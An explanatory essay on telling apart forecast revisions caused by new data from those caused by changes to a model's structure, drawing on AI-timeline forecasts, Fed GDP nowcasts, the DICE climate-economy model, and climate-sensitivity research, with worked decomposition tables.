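# When revising a model's structure moves forecasts more than new data does

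## What a forecasting model contains and why its forecasts move

A forecasting model is a set of equations that turns past measurements into an estimate of what comes next. Its forecast changes when new measurements arrive or when the modellers rewrite the equations. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, released a new model of how AI will come to automate AI research. The group's forecast for the full automation of coding became about three to five years later than before. The group said that better modelling had shifted its views more than new evidence had. In November 2026 new evidence moved the forecast earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluator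 METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate.

Readers have good reason to ask whether new data or a change to the model's equations moved a forecast. Other forecasters need to take account of new data, even if they use different models, but not of a change to one model's equations. Such a change also implies that the old forecast was a poor interpretation of facts already available, so readers may fairly wonder how long the new equations will last. The uncertainty range published with a forecast is not much help here, because it usually comes from varying the numbers within one set of equations.

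### Structure, parameters, inputs and observations

Suppose that a company counts the users of a new service every month, in thousands, and finds roughly 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. One analyst assumes that the number doubles at a steady pace for good:

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

Another assumes that growth slows as the service runs out of people to sign up:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

A model's *structure* is its equations, including the variables and causal links in them. The *parameters* are the numbers inside a fixed structure: the starting level N₀, the doubling time T and, in the second equation only, the ceiling K. The monthly counts are the *observations*, or data. Many models also need *input series*, quantities that come from outside the model and change over time. For example, if the doubling time depended on the advertising budget, the analysts would need the past budget and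 a projection of the future one.

With a doubling time of one month and a ceiling of 1,000, the two equations give these values:

| Month | Steady doubling | Growth towards a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

At month 5 the curves are 3% apart, so a counting error of a few percent hides the difference. By month 20 one curve is about a thousand times as high as the other. The first six counts are also little help in estimating the ceiling, since a K of 10,000 fits them just as well as a K of 1,000.

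This problem has arisen with real data in AI forecasting. METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's original analysis fitted an exponential to the horizons of leading AIs and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 of those AIs. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, which had already passed. A curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so it allowed only one more doubling after that date.

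On the raw horizons, the S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for the exponential. This gap is not decisive, because the S-curve has an extra parameter and METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where a miss on a weak early AI counts as much as a proportional miss on a strong recent one. Ge and colleagues themselves held that the data alone could not rule out either shape. Better curve-fitting could not settle the question, but results from later AIs showed that the early plateau did not come. METR's plot ran until May 2026, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reproduced it, describes an exponential rise.

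### Eight causes that look alike from outside

A forecast revision appears in the news as a new date replacing an old one. At least eight different things can cause the change.

| Cause | What changes | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| New observations | The stock of measurements grows | Data revision |
| Corrected observations | Old measurements take new values | Data revision |
| Re-estimated parameters | Numbers inside the same equations | Borderline |
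| Changed input projections | The assumed future of an outside quantity | Borderline |
| Bug fix | The equations that the computer runs | Structural revision |
| New mechanism | The equations or causal links themselves | Structural revision |
| Changed definition | The event to forecast | Neither |
| Changed measuring instrument | The yardstick behind the observations | Borderline |

A data revision can be small. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July more data had come in, and the figure rose to about 75%.

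A new mechanism moved the forecasts of the model behind *AI 2027*. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built two versions of the model to forecast when a *superhuman coder* (SC) would arrive, meaning an AI that does any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version extended the trend in time horizons. The other, benchmarks-and-gaps, started from the date when AIs would master a test of research engineering and added the time needed to close the remaining gaps. In May 2025 Eli Lifland changed the equation for software progress to account better for diminishing returns, so that each doubling of total research effort produced the same amount of progress. With no new facts about AI added, this change moved the median date 13 months later in the first version and 8 months later in the second.

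A bug fix counts as a structural cause because it changes the forecast without any change in the data. Unlike the other structural causes, it may leave the model's written description unchanged, so someone who knows only that description won't see why the forecast moved.

Changes to parameters are harder to classify. When a fixed procedure re-estimates the doubling time from a new measurement, the change is a data revision. But forecasters often set parameters by judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains both kinds of change. Lifland shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his from 5.5 to 4, partly because newly tested AIs had kept to the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that he thought full coding automation would require, from three years to one, because Claude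 Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No equation connects that AI with the threshold, so another forecaster could accept every measurement and leave the threshold unchanged.

Input projections raise a similar difficulty because their future values are themselves forecasts, made by someone else or by another method. In the May 2025 revision, a new schedule for the growth of the research workforce added four months to the benchmarks-and-gaps median but did not change the other median. Changes to input projections are best reported separately, as are changes to parameters that rest on judgement.

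Changing a milestone's definition can move its forecast date even if the forecasters' views about the world stay the same. The SC milestone requires 30 times as many AI agents as the company has human research engineers, each working at 30 times the speed of its best engineer. The AI Futures Project later switched to the *Automated Coder* (AC), the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. AC is somewhat easier to reach, so comparing an old SC date with a new AC date understates any move to later dates and overstates any move to earlier ones.

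Measurements are the hardest borderline case to classify, because they often depend on models of their own. METR estimates an AI's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AIs rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. They found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their method gives different horizons from the same test results. This is a change to the structure of the statistical model, but a forecaster who takes the published horizons as given would see it as corrected data.

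Real revisions usually combine these causes. The April 2026 update included METR's new Time Horizon 1.1, results for three more AIs, the shorter doubling times and Kokotajlo's lower threshold. His median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, but the update does not show how much each of the four changes contributed.

### When structure outweighs data

The assumed shape of growth matters more the further a forecast extrapolates. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, doubling every 4.5 months, and allowed three shapes of growth: each doubling takes as long as the last, 10% less time, or 10% more. The first three doublings, which bring the horizon to two hours, take similar times under all three assumptions (13.5, 12.2 and 14.9 months). But Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder (SC) was a horizon of ten working years, a little over 16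 doublings from the starting point. A simple calculation from these numbers, leaving out any speed-up of research by AI, gives about six years to reach that horizon with steady doubling, three if doublings get shorter and fourteen if they get longer.

A model's structure also determines how much its parameters matter. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, and the curve passes every horizon, however long, before then. Raising the threshold from ten years to a thousand adds only about four months, compared with thirty under steady doubling. A dispute about the right threshold could therefore come from a disagreement about the shape of the curve.

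In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave this sensitivity as one reason for trying other measures. They prefer coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding. In the simplest version, with Kokotajlo's medians, uplift starts at 2, its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and AC arrives when uplift reaches 20, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AC arrives in 18 months. That is a difference of three months, compared with three years in the horizon model. The uplift figures come largely from surveys and personal estimates, so the method sacrifices some measurement quality for a shorter extrapolation. That seems worthwhile when the shape of the curve is the main uncertainty.

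Scarce data make the problem worse. Data from a dozen or so leading AIs can show a recent growth rate fairly well but give little information about curvature, so people end up choosing the curvature. Lifland gave steady doubling a 45% chance, ever-shorter doublings 45% and ever-longer ones 10%, and Nikola Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. Data from one more AI would have changed those weights very little. A month later, Lifland made the chance of ever-shorter doublings start lower and rise with the horizon, and that change alone moved the median of the time-horizon version by five months.

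Feedback loops are the remaining reason. In models of AI research, better AI speeds up research, which brings better AI sooner, so an error early in the loop affects everything after it. A coding mistake in the April 2025 model shows this effect. The intended formula raises the research speed-up smoothly from 1.1 in the present to 8.5 when SC arrives, with a value of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead of its excess over 1, which gave 3.06. Both endpoints were still correct, but the mistake shifted the median for SC by about nine months. The larger revision of December 2025 also came mainly from this part of the model.

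### Outputs, beliefs and the choice of a single date

A forecaster's *all-things-considered forecast* is what they believe after adjusting the model's output for whatever the model leaves out. In April 2025 the two versions of the model gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028 for SC, but his own median was 2030, because he allowed for missing factors and for the chance that the framework was poor. Adjustments can go in either direction. In January 2026 he placed AC about a year and a half later than the new model did. He placed *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, about a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model omitted the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. If a later version adds one of these mechanisms, its output will move, but his own forecast may hardly change because it already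 accounts for that mechanism.

People might call any of several dates in a single model output "the forecast". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes three. The *mode* is the most likely single year. The *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The third date comes from a *median-parameter run*, a single run of the model with every parameter at its median. With Lifland's settings, the time-horizon model of April 2025 had its mode in 2026 and its median in August 2027.

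The mode comes first because the distribution has a long right tail. The event could happen decades after the most likely date, but it can't happen earlier than today. In a reader discussion, the AI Futures Project added that computing power and research staff grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads the late outcomes over even more years.

The gap between a median and a median-parameter run is less intuitive. Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to last 1, 2 or 10 months. Each stage has a median of 2 months, so the median-parameter run gives 4. But the median across all nine combinations is 11 months, because one slow stage is enough to delay the whole project, and five of the nine combinations include at least one. The example is deliberately coarse, but benchmarks-and-gaps added up seven stages with similarly lopsided distributions. For one of them, Lifland's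 median was 6 months and his 80% range was 0.8 to 45 months.

Mixing up these dates makes it look as if forecasters made revisions that they didn't make. After the new model came out, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other papers compared the old mode, 2027, with a median-parameter run of the new model. They also treated the run as Kokotajlo's view, although the website was showing Lifland's parameters by default. A TechCentral.ie report seems to make the same comparison, with autonomous coding moving from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo's forecast did move later, but by less than such comparisons suggest. His median for TED-AI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

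## How to split a revision into structure and data

Modellers can find out why two forecasts differ by running both the old and the new model on both the old and the new data. The published forecasts supply two of these four runs, the old model on the old data and the new model on the new data. The other two are no use as forecasts, so modellers have to produce them specially.

### Four runs and an invented example

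F(S, D) is the forecast from a model with structure S and data D. The subscript 0 marks the old version of each, and 1 marks the new. The numbers below are invented dates, in decimal years, that a model might give for some AI milestone.

| | Old data (D₀) | New data (D₁) | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old structure (S₀) | 2027.0 | 2027.6 | +0.6 |
| New structure (S₁) | 2031.2 | 2032.0 | +0.8 |
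| Effect of the structure | +4.2 | +4.4 | |

The published forecast moved five years later, from 2027.0 to 2032.0. Three differences between cells account for the move:

- Structural effect, on the old data: F(S₁, D₀) − F(S₀, D₀) = 4.2 years
- Data effect, under the old structure: F(S₀, D₁) − F(S₀, D₀) = 0.6 years
- Interaction: F(S₁, D₁) − F(S₁, D₀) − F(S₀, D₁) + F(S₀, D₀) = 0.2 years

The interaction exists because the new data have a larger effect in the new model than in the old one. This could happen if, say, the data show slower growth and the new model extrapolates that growth over a longer period.

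A modeller who wants to report only two numbers has to include the interaction in one or both of them. Updating the data first gives 0.6 years for data and 4.4 for structure, while updating the structure first gives 0.8 for data and 4.2 for structure. Nothing in the model makes either order more correct, so a common solution is to average them, which gives 0.7 years for data and 4.3 for structure. This average is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

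The average can mislead when the interaction is large. Suppose that neither a new feedback loop nor new data would move the forecast alone, but together they move it by three years. The Shapley value still assigns 1.5 years to each. In such a case, it is better to publish all four dates, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new data.

Readers may also want the data's effect under one model rather than the average. Someone who now accepts the new model should compare its forecast of 2032.0 with 2031.2, the date it would have given before the new data arrived. The data moved that forecast by 0.8 years, compared with 0.6 years for a reader who still prefers the old model.

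When the modellers run the new model on the old data, any parameter they estimate has to come from the old data too, or part of the data effect will appear as a structural effect. If the forecast is the median of many random simulations, all four runs should use the same random draws, because simulation noise could easily produce a difference of 0.2 years.

### A real table from the Atlanta Fed

In April 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta published the numbers for a table of this kind. Its GDPNow model estimates quarterly US GDP growth before the official figure comes out. The news site Mining.com reported in *Atlanta Fed introduces new GDP estimation model adjusted for gold trade* that US imports of physical gold had jumped from $2.08 billion in November 2024 to $28.69 billion in January 2025. The GDP calculation subtracts imports, but official statisticians do not count this gold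 as investment, so a model that treats gold bars as ordinary imports subtracts them without an offsetting addition.

According to the model's developer, Higgins (2025), in *The Switch*, GDPNow made no allowance for gold imports before 6 March 2025. For most of April the bank published one estimate with the gold trade and one without it, as the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025) explains, and on 30 April the version without it became the standard. The estimates for the first quarter, at annual rates, come from investingLive's *Atlanta GDPNow growth estimate adjusted for exports and imports of gold* (2025):

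| | 17 April | 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | −2.2% | −2.5% |
| Model adjusted for gold | −0.1% | −0.4% |

The change of structure raised the estimate by 2.1 percentage points on either date. A week of new data lowered it by 0.3 points in either model, so the interaction is zero to the nearest tenth. This makes sense because the new data lowered estimated growth in private investment from 8.9% to 7.1% in both versions. Someone who compared the standard estimate of 17 April (−2.2%) with the adjusted estimate of 24 April (−0.4%) might have concluded that the economic news was good, when it was slightly bad.

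New data also prompted the change in structure, since the flaw became serious only when gold imports surged. The table shows how much of the change in the estimate came from each step, but not why the modellers took that step. Anyone whose model already handled gold correctly had no reason to raise their estimate by 2.1 points.

### More than two changes

The same method works for three or more changes. Suppose that the modellers in the invented example also lower the capability threshold for the milestone, on their own judgement. There are now eight possible runs:

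| Changes made | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 2027.0 |
| Data | 2027.6 |
| Threshold | 2026.0 |
| Structure | 2031.2 |
| Data and threshold | 2026.6 |
| Data and structure | 2032.0 |
| Threshold and structure | 2029.6 |
| All three | 2030.4 |

The total revision is 3.4 years. The effect of the structure now ranges from 3.6 years, if it comes straight after the threshold, to 4.4, if it comes straight after the data. There are six possible orders, and averaging over them gives +4.0 years for structure, +0.7 for data and −1.3 for the threshold. For n changes, the general formula for the share of change i is

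φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ F(T with i) − F(T) ]

The sum covers every set T of the other changes, including the empty set, and |T| is the number of changes in T. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the changes in T come before i. The second bracket is the effect of adding i after those changes.

Every further change doubles the number of runs, so ten changes need 1,024. A shorter method measures each change twice, by adding it alone to the old model and by removing it alone from the new model, so ten changes need only 22 runs. In the example, adding the new structure to the old model moves the date by 4.2 years, and removing it from the new model moves it by 3.8. The average is 4.0, the same as the Shapley value. The two methods always agree when the changes interact only in pairs.

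Making the changes one after another in a single sequence of runs takes even less computing. The shares add up exactly to the total revision, but they depend on the order of the changes. Modellers who publish only one sequence should state the order and, ideally, repeat the runs in reverse order to see how much the shares change.

### How nowcasters explain each change

Some economists divide up forecast revisions every week. *Nowcasting* is the estimation of present conditions, such as this quarter's GDP growth, from figures that come out before the official one. Central banks want to know why an estimate moved as well as how far, and Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Nowcasting*, set out a formula that answers this:

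new estimate − old estimate = Σ bⱼ · (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)

Here xⱼ is a newly released figure, such as industrial production, and x̂ⱼ is the model's prediction of it from the earlier data. The difference is the *news*. The weight bⱼ reflects how informative that figure is about GDP. *Nowcasting with daily data* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2011) credits Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno with the formal proof of the link between news and revisions.

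Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the estimate of GDP growth is 2.0%. The model predicts that industrial production will rise by 0.3%, but production falls by 0.1%. With a weight of 0.5, this surprise of −0.4 lowers the estimate by 0.2 points. The model also predicts that retail sales will rise by 0.2%, but they rise by 0.6%. With a weight of 0.25, this surprise of 0.4 raises the estimate by 0.1 points. The new estimate is 1.9%. If both figures had matched the predictions, the estimate would have stayed at 2.0%, even if newspapers had called the sales strong.

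If a newly tested AI's time horizon falls exactly on a model's trend line, forecasters using that model have no reason to move its central date, however impressive the AI is. But an AI that stays on the recent trend can still give new information to a forecaster who expected the trend to slow.

The method needs a model that predicts every input as well as GDP. Simpler models, which relate GDP to quarterly averages of one or a few monthly indicators, don't predict their inputs, so they can't measure the surprises. The split also depends on order, as in the two-by-two table. If retail sales come out first, the model may change its prediction for industrial production, which would make the later surprise larger or smaller.

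The formula holds the structure fixed, so all the news in it counts as a data effect. But the weights and the predictions both come from the model, so the same week's figures would produce a different revision under a new structure. The difference between the two revisions is the interaction between structure and data.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a calculation of this kind every Friday with its Staff Nowcast. In the update of 7 July 2023, for example, the estimate fell by 0.6 percentage points, which the bank attributed to weak manufacturing surveys and international trade data. The bank re-estimates the model's parameters on the first Wednesday of each quarter and keeps the effect of re-estimation separate from the news.

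Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, worked out what the current model would have estimated in earlier years, using only the data available at each date. They then split the movements in those estimates by cause. In 2014–2016, news caused about 82% of the movement, corrections to old figures 11%, and parameter changes 6.8%. By 2021–2022, parameter changes caused 19%. The average quarterly movement had also quadrupled, so the movement due to parameters was about eleven times as large. The parameter category is a little too broad for a clean comparison because it includes updates to the model's list of outliers, the extreme observations that it treats as one-off shocks.

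The pandemic shows how large these effects can be. In the reconstruction, the estimate for the third quarter of 2020 reached +51.0% on 2 July. Re-estimating the parameters then lowered it to +27.0%, with no change to the equations. The official figure was eventually 33.4%. Without a separate entry for parameters, a reader might have thought the economy had worsened sharply.

### Twenty-five years of revisions to DICE

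William Nordhaus applied similar accounting to a much longer forecast. His DICE model links economic growth, emissions, warming and the damage warming does to the economy. It estimates the *social cost of carbon*, the economic harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (Nordhaus, 2018) compares the model's 1992 version with the one he published in 2017.

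Even putting the two versions into the same units took some judgement. The 1992 model measured output in 1989 dollars at market exchange rates. The later one used 2010 dollars and adjusted for differences in purchasing power between countries. The conversion factor could be from about 1.5 to 2.0, depending on the price index, and Nordhaus chose 2.0. He went from the old model to the new one in steps, and this choice affected only the first, because the second reset output to its 2015 level.

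Most of the large revisions were to the economic parts of the model. World output, climate damages and the social cost of carbon all changed sharply, while the environmental parts changed much less. Nordhaus's explanation is that scientists already understood the environmental processes fairly well by the early 1990s. DICE expresses damages as a share of world output, and the revisions raised both future output and that share. Both changes increase the harm from an extra tonne of emissions, and therefore the social cost of carbon.

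He also divided each revision by the forecast's estimated uncertainty, which he measured as the standard deviation across many random simulations:

| Projection | Revision, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Output per person | +1.04 |
| Damage from 3°C of warming | +0.77 |
| Carbon dioxide per unit of output | −0.70 |
| World output in 2100 | +1.03 |
| Industrial emissions in 2100 | −0.15 |
| Temperature in 2100 | +1.22 |

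The forecast for emissions in 2100 hardly moved because two large revisions largely cancelled out. Nordhaus now expected a much larger economy that emitted less carbon per dollar. Someone looking only at emissions would have thought little in the model had changed. The temperature forecast moved by more standard deviations than the output forecast did. The environmental revisions were smaller, but so was the uncertainty around them. These standard deviations come from later versions of the model, so they don't show whether the 1992 uncertainty ranges were wide enough.

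To split a revision into structure and data, a modeller has to separate the changes within each module, because dividing the revision by module can leave the two mixed. Nordhaus's comparison includes scientific advances, revised data, corrected mistakes and the passage of time, and a single module can contain all four.

For the next version of DICE, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, put the damage from 3°C of warming at 3.12% of world output. A survey of published studies supplied 1.62 points, up from 1.22 in the previous version. They added 1 point for *tipping points*, abrupt and hard-to-reverse changes in the climate system, and 0.5 for effects that the studies left out. The increase in the survey figure is roughly a data revision. The allowance for tipping points represents a new mechanism, although it enters an unchanged equation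 as part of the same coefficient. The last 0.5 is a judgement. All three appear in the model as one number, almost twice as large as before.

### What can spoil the split

A run may be missing because the old code no longer works or nobody kept the old data. Sometimes the old model runs but works poorly on the new data. The New York Fed suspended its original nowcast in September 2021 because the pandemic's volatility had made the model hard to estimate. When Almuzara and colleagues compared the original with the redesigned version, they gave the old model's errors only for the years up to 2019. The two were about equally accurate in those years, with mean squared errors just before the official release of 1.3 for the new model and 1.5 for the old. The comparison doesn't show how the old model would have done during the pandemic, which led to the redesign.

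If the old code is lost, modellers can rebuild the model from its written description, but they should check that the rebuilt version reproduces the old published forecast before using it. If the new data are of a kind that the old model cannot use, their effect under the old structure is zero by construction, and any effect they have in the new model counts as part of the interaction.

**Several changes in one release.** DICE-2023 raised its damage estimate and lowered the average discount rate for 2020–2100 from 4.2% to 3.9% a year. It also added a new carbon cycle, in which the land and oceans absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows. Readers can't tell from the published results of the 2016 and 2023 versions how much each change contributed to the higher social cost of carbon. Barrage and Nordhaus published their code, so outsiders could in principle run the intermediate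 versions. The redesign of the New York nowcast changed the data as well as the equations. It dropped two data series and used all the data since 1985 for estimation, instead of only the latest 15 years. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation replaced its COVID-19 model in May 2020, just as US states were relaxing their restrictions, which made it hard to separate the effect of the new model from that of the policy changes.

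The effects of changes like those in DICE also tend to multiply, because the social cost of carbon is a sum of discounted damages. Suppose doubling the damages raises it by 100% and lowering the discount rate raises it by 20%. Together they raise it by 140%, which leaves an interaction of 20 percentage points. If the effects are expressed as ratios, there is no interaction, since 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. The size of an interaction therefore depends partly on the scale, and modellers should choose the scale before they see which one gives the smaller interaction.

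The split between structure and data can mislead when modellers choose parameters after seeing the output. For example, if a new structure gives 2035 and the modellers think this is too late, they might adjust a parameter until the model gives 2032. The split will then show a parameter effect of −3 years alongside the structural effect. But those three years come from the modellers' prior opinion about the date, which readers can't detect from a table of runs.

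The best protection is to fix the model in advance. Once the Atlanta Fed (2017) starts forecasting a quarter, it holds any improvements to GDPNow's code until after the first official estimate, so that all forecasts for that quarter use the same method. In April 2025, the second, gold-adjusted estimate showed readers the effect of a correction before it became part of the standard model.

Even a well-motivated redesign can rely on hindsight. The redesigned New York nowcast has a COVID factor that is active only from March to September 2020. Nobody could have specified those dates in advance, so the model's reconstructed performance in 2020 is weaker evidence than a live forecast would have been. Almuzara and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's techniques are newer than most of the quarters in their test.

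Some observations are themselves model outputs. If a forecaster replaces METR's time horizons with those Nguyen and Fithian obtained from the same tests using a different statistical model, a two-by-two table will count the whole effect as data. Economists have the same problem with the output gap, the difference between actual and potential GDP, because they can't observe potential GDP directly.

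The remedy is to start with the raw results and treat the measurement model as a third change, with its own share of the revision. For an AI forecast, this means applying the old and new measurement models to both the old and new test results, then running both versions of the forecasting model on each of the four resulting sets of horizons. Forecasters can do these eight runs only if the evaluator publishes results for each task.

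## Climate sensitivity and testing a new structure against independent evidence

Running the old and new structures side by side shows how far the forecast moves, but not which structure is better. To judge that, modellers need evidence they did not use to build the new one. Climate scientists have spent decades looking for such evidence, much of it to estimate *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the eventual global warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Modellers set this number directly in a simple model such as DICE, but in a full climate model it results from the equations for air, oceans, ice and clouds, so changing any of them can change it.

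In the late 1980s scientists at the UK Met Office changed how their climate model represented clouds, and its sensitivity fell from 5.2°C to 1.9°C. Mitchell, Senior and Ingram (1989), in *CO2 and climate*, reported that changes between ice and liquid water in clouds might substantially reduce warming. The individual steps appear in a table by Cubasch and Cess, in *Processes and Modelling*, a chapter of the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1990:

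| Treatment of clouds | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Cloud amount depends on humidity, with fixed brightness | 5.2°C |
| Model tracks the water in clouds | 2.7°C |
| Same, with a different treatment of ice | 3.2°C |
| Model tracks the water, and brightness can vary | 1.9°C |

All four versions had the same grid and simplified ocean and were run with the same doubling of carbon dioxide, so the whole 3.3°C change came from revising the model's structure. Revising the land surface, by contrast, had left the sensitivity at 5.2°C.

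### Why clouds cause most of the disagreement

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and, in a stable climate, emits the same amount as heat. Doubling carbon dioxide cuts the emitted heat by about 4 watts, so the planet warms until it again emits as much as it absorbs. If nothing else changed, each degree of warming would raise emission by 3.3 watts, and the planet would warm by 4 / 3.3 = 1.2°C.

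But warming also changes other things that affect the balance. These effects are called *feedbacks*, and the best understood involves water vapour. Warmer air holds more of it, and water vapour is itself a greenhouse gas, so emission rises by only 2.3 watts per degree. The extra vapour also absorbs 0.2 watts more sunlight per degree. With these values, which come from Cubasch and Cess, the warming is

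4 / (2.3 − 0.2) = 1.9°C

Because feedbacks are in the denominator, equal changes to them don't change the warming by equal amounts. If other feedbacks lower the denominator from 2.1 to 1.6, the warming rises from 1.9°C to 2.5°C. Two more reductions of the same size raise it to 3.6°C and then to 6.7°C, so an error in one feedback affects the result most in a model that is already sensitive.

Clouds trap about 31 watts of heat per square metre and reflect about 44 watts of sunlight, which leaves a net cooling of 13 watts. If a doubling of carbon dioxide reduced that cooling to 11 watts, the change would add half as much again to the 4 watts from the doubling itself. Even the sign of the feedback is hard to work out from basic physics, because fewer clouds would let more heat escape but also let more sunlight in, and higher clouds would trap more heat.

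Climate models can't simulate individual clouds because their grid cells are far too large. Modellers instead estimate cloud cover and brightness from the average conditions in each cell, using simplified formulas that differ between teams. Ceppi, Brient and colleagues, in *Cloud feedback mechanisms and their representation in global climate models*, call cloud feedback by far the largest source of uncertainty in how much warming the models simulate.

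The Met Office's original formula did not account for whether clouds were made of ice or droplets. Ice crystals tend to grow and fall out of a cloud, whereas small droplets stay in the air longer. When warming turns some of the ice into droplets, the cloud can hold more water, last longer and reflect more sunlight. Mitchell, Senior and Ingram found that this negative feedback was concentrated in the middle latitudes. A model with fixed cloud brightness captures only part of it, which fits the further drop from 2.7°C to 1.9°C once brightness could vary.

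### Newer models with higher sensitivities

Thirty years later the same process helped to push sensitivities up. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations from the world's modelling centres, all run under the same conditions. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, compared its fifth and sixth generations:

| | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
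|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 28 | 27 |
| Range of sensitivities | 2.1–4.7°C | 1.8–5.6°C |
| Mean sensitivity | 3.3°C | 3.9°C |
| Warming from cloud feedback | 0.7°C | 1.0°C |
| Part of that from clouds outside the tropics | 0.1°C | 0.4°C |

Ten of the newer models had sensitivities above 4.5°C, then the top of the range that most climate scientists considered likely. Because some of the models are closely related, Zelinka and colleagues averaged the models from each centre before testing for significance, which left 17 results from the older generation and 19 from the newer one. After this averaging, a rise in the mean as large as the one observed could fairly easily arise by chance (p = 0.16), but the increase in the spread was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

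They also split the rise in the mean (0.55°C before rounding) into its sources, as a modeller would with a forecast revision. They gave the older models the newer average feedback, then gave the newer models the older one, and averaged the two effects. Feedbacks accounted for 0.33°C of the rise. The initial heating from carbon dioxide, calculated the same way, accounted for 0.11°C. The rest came from a change in how those two quantities vary together across models.

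The stronger cloud feedback came from low clouds, mainly outside the tropics. In the older models, warmer seas in the middle latitudes tended to go with more low clouds, and wetter ones. In the newer models this link had almost disappeared. A plausible reason, suggested by Zelinka and colleagues, is that the newer models' clouds already contain more *supercooled* water, which stays liquid below freezing point. With less ice left to melt, warming brightens the clouds less, which weakens the negative feedback described in 1989.

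Satellite observations supported the change in the simulated clouds. CESM2, a leading American model, had more supercooled water over the Southern Ocean than its predecessor, which largely corrected a known fault. Yet its sensitivity rose above 5°C, from 4°C or less in earlier versions. Improving one part of a model can make its overall result worse if an error elsewhere had been cancelling out the old fault. In *Climate simulations*, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) expect models to converge as they become more realistic, but note that individual improvements can shift a model's sensitivity in the meantime.

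### Comparing the models with recorded warming

CESM2 reproduced twentieth-century warming well, but this was weak support for its high sensitivity. To match the temperature record, its developers had adjusted how *aerosols*, small airborne particles, affect clouds in the model. Many industrial aerosols cool the climate, so a model that exaggerates both this cooling and the warming from greenhouse gases can still get the net warming about right.

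Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues (2020), in *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models*, reduced this problem by using the warming trend after about 1980. Total cooling from aerosols changed little over that period, so greenhouse gases caused most of the warming. Some models that match the overall rise since the nineteenth century show too little warming before 1980 and too much afterwards.

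Across the newer models, the warming trend from 1981 to 2017 was closely correlated (0.82) with the *transient climate response*, which is the warming reached after carbon dioxide has grown by 1% a year for 70 years and about doubled. The trend is less closely linked to equilibrium sensitivity, which also depends on slow changes in the oceans. Using the observed trend for 1981–2014, Tokarska and colleagues lowered the median transient response from 1.95°C to 1.60°C. Seven of the ten models with sensitivities above 4.5°C had warmed at rates inconsistent with the observations. The researchers concluded that such high sensitivities were unlikely but not strictly ruled out.

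### The ice-age test and an outdated limit in the code

The last ice age offered a harder test. About 21,000 years ago, the air held much less carbon dioxide, and ice sheets covered large parts of the northern continents. Chemical traces in ocean sediments suggest that the planet was 4.4°C to 6.8°C colder than before industrialization. *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) reports that CESM2 simulated more than 11°C of cooling under those conditions. The researchers therefore judged the model's sensitivity incompatible with the evidence and its projections of future warming probably too high.

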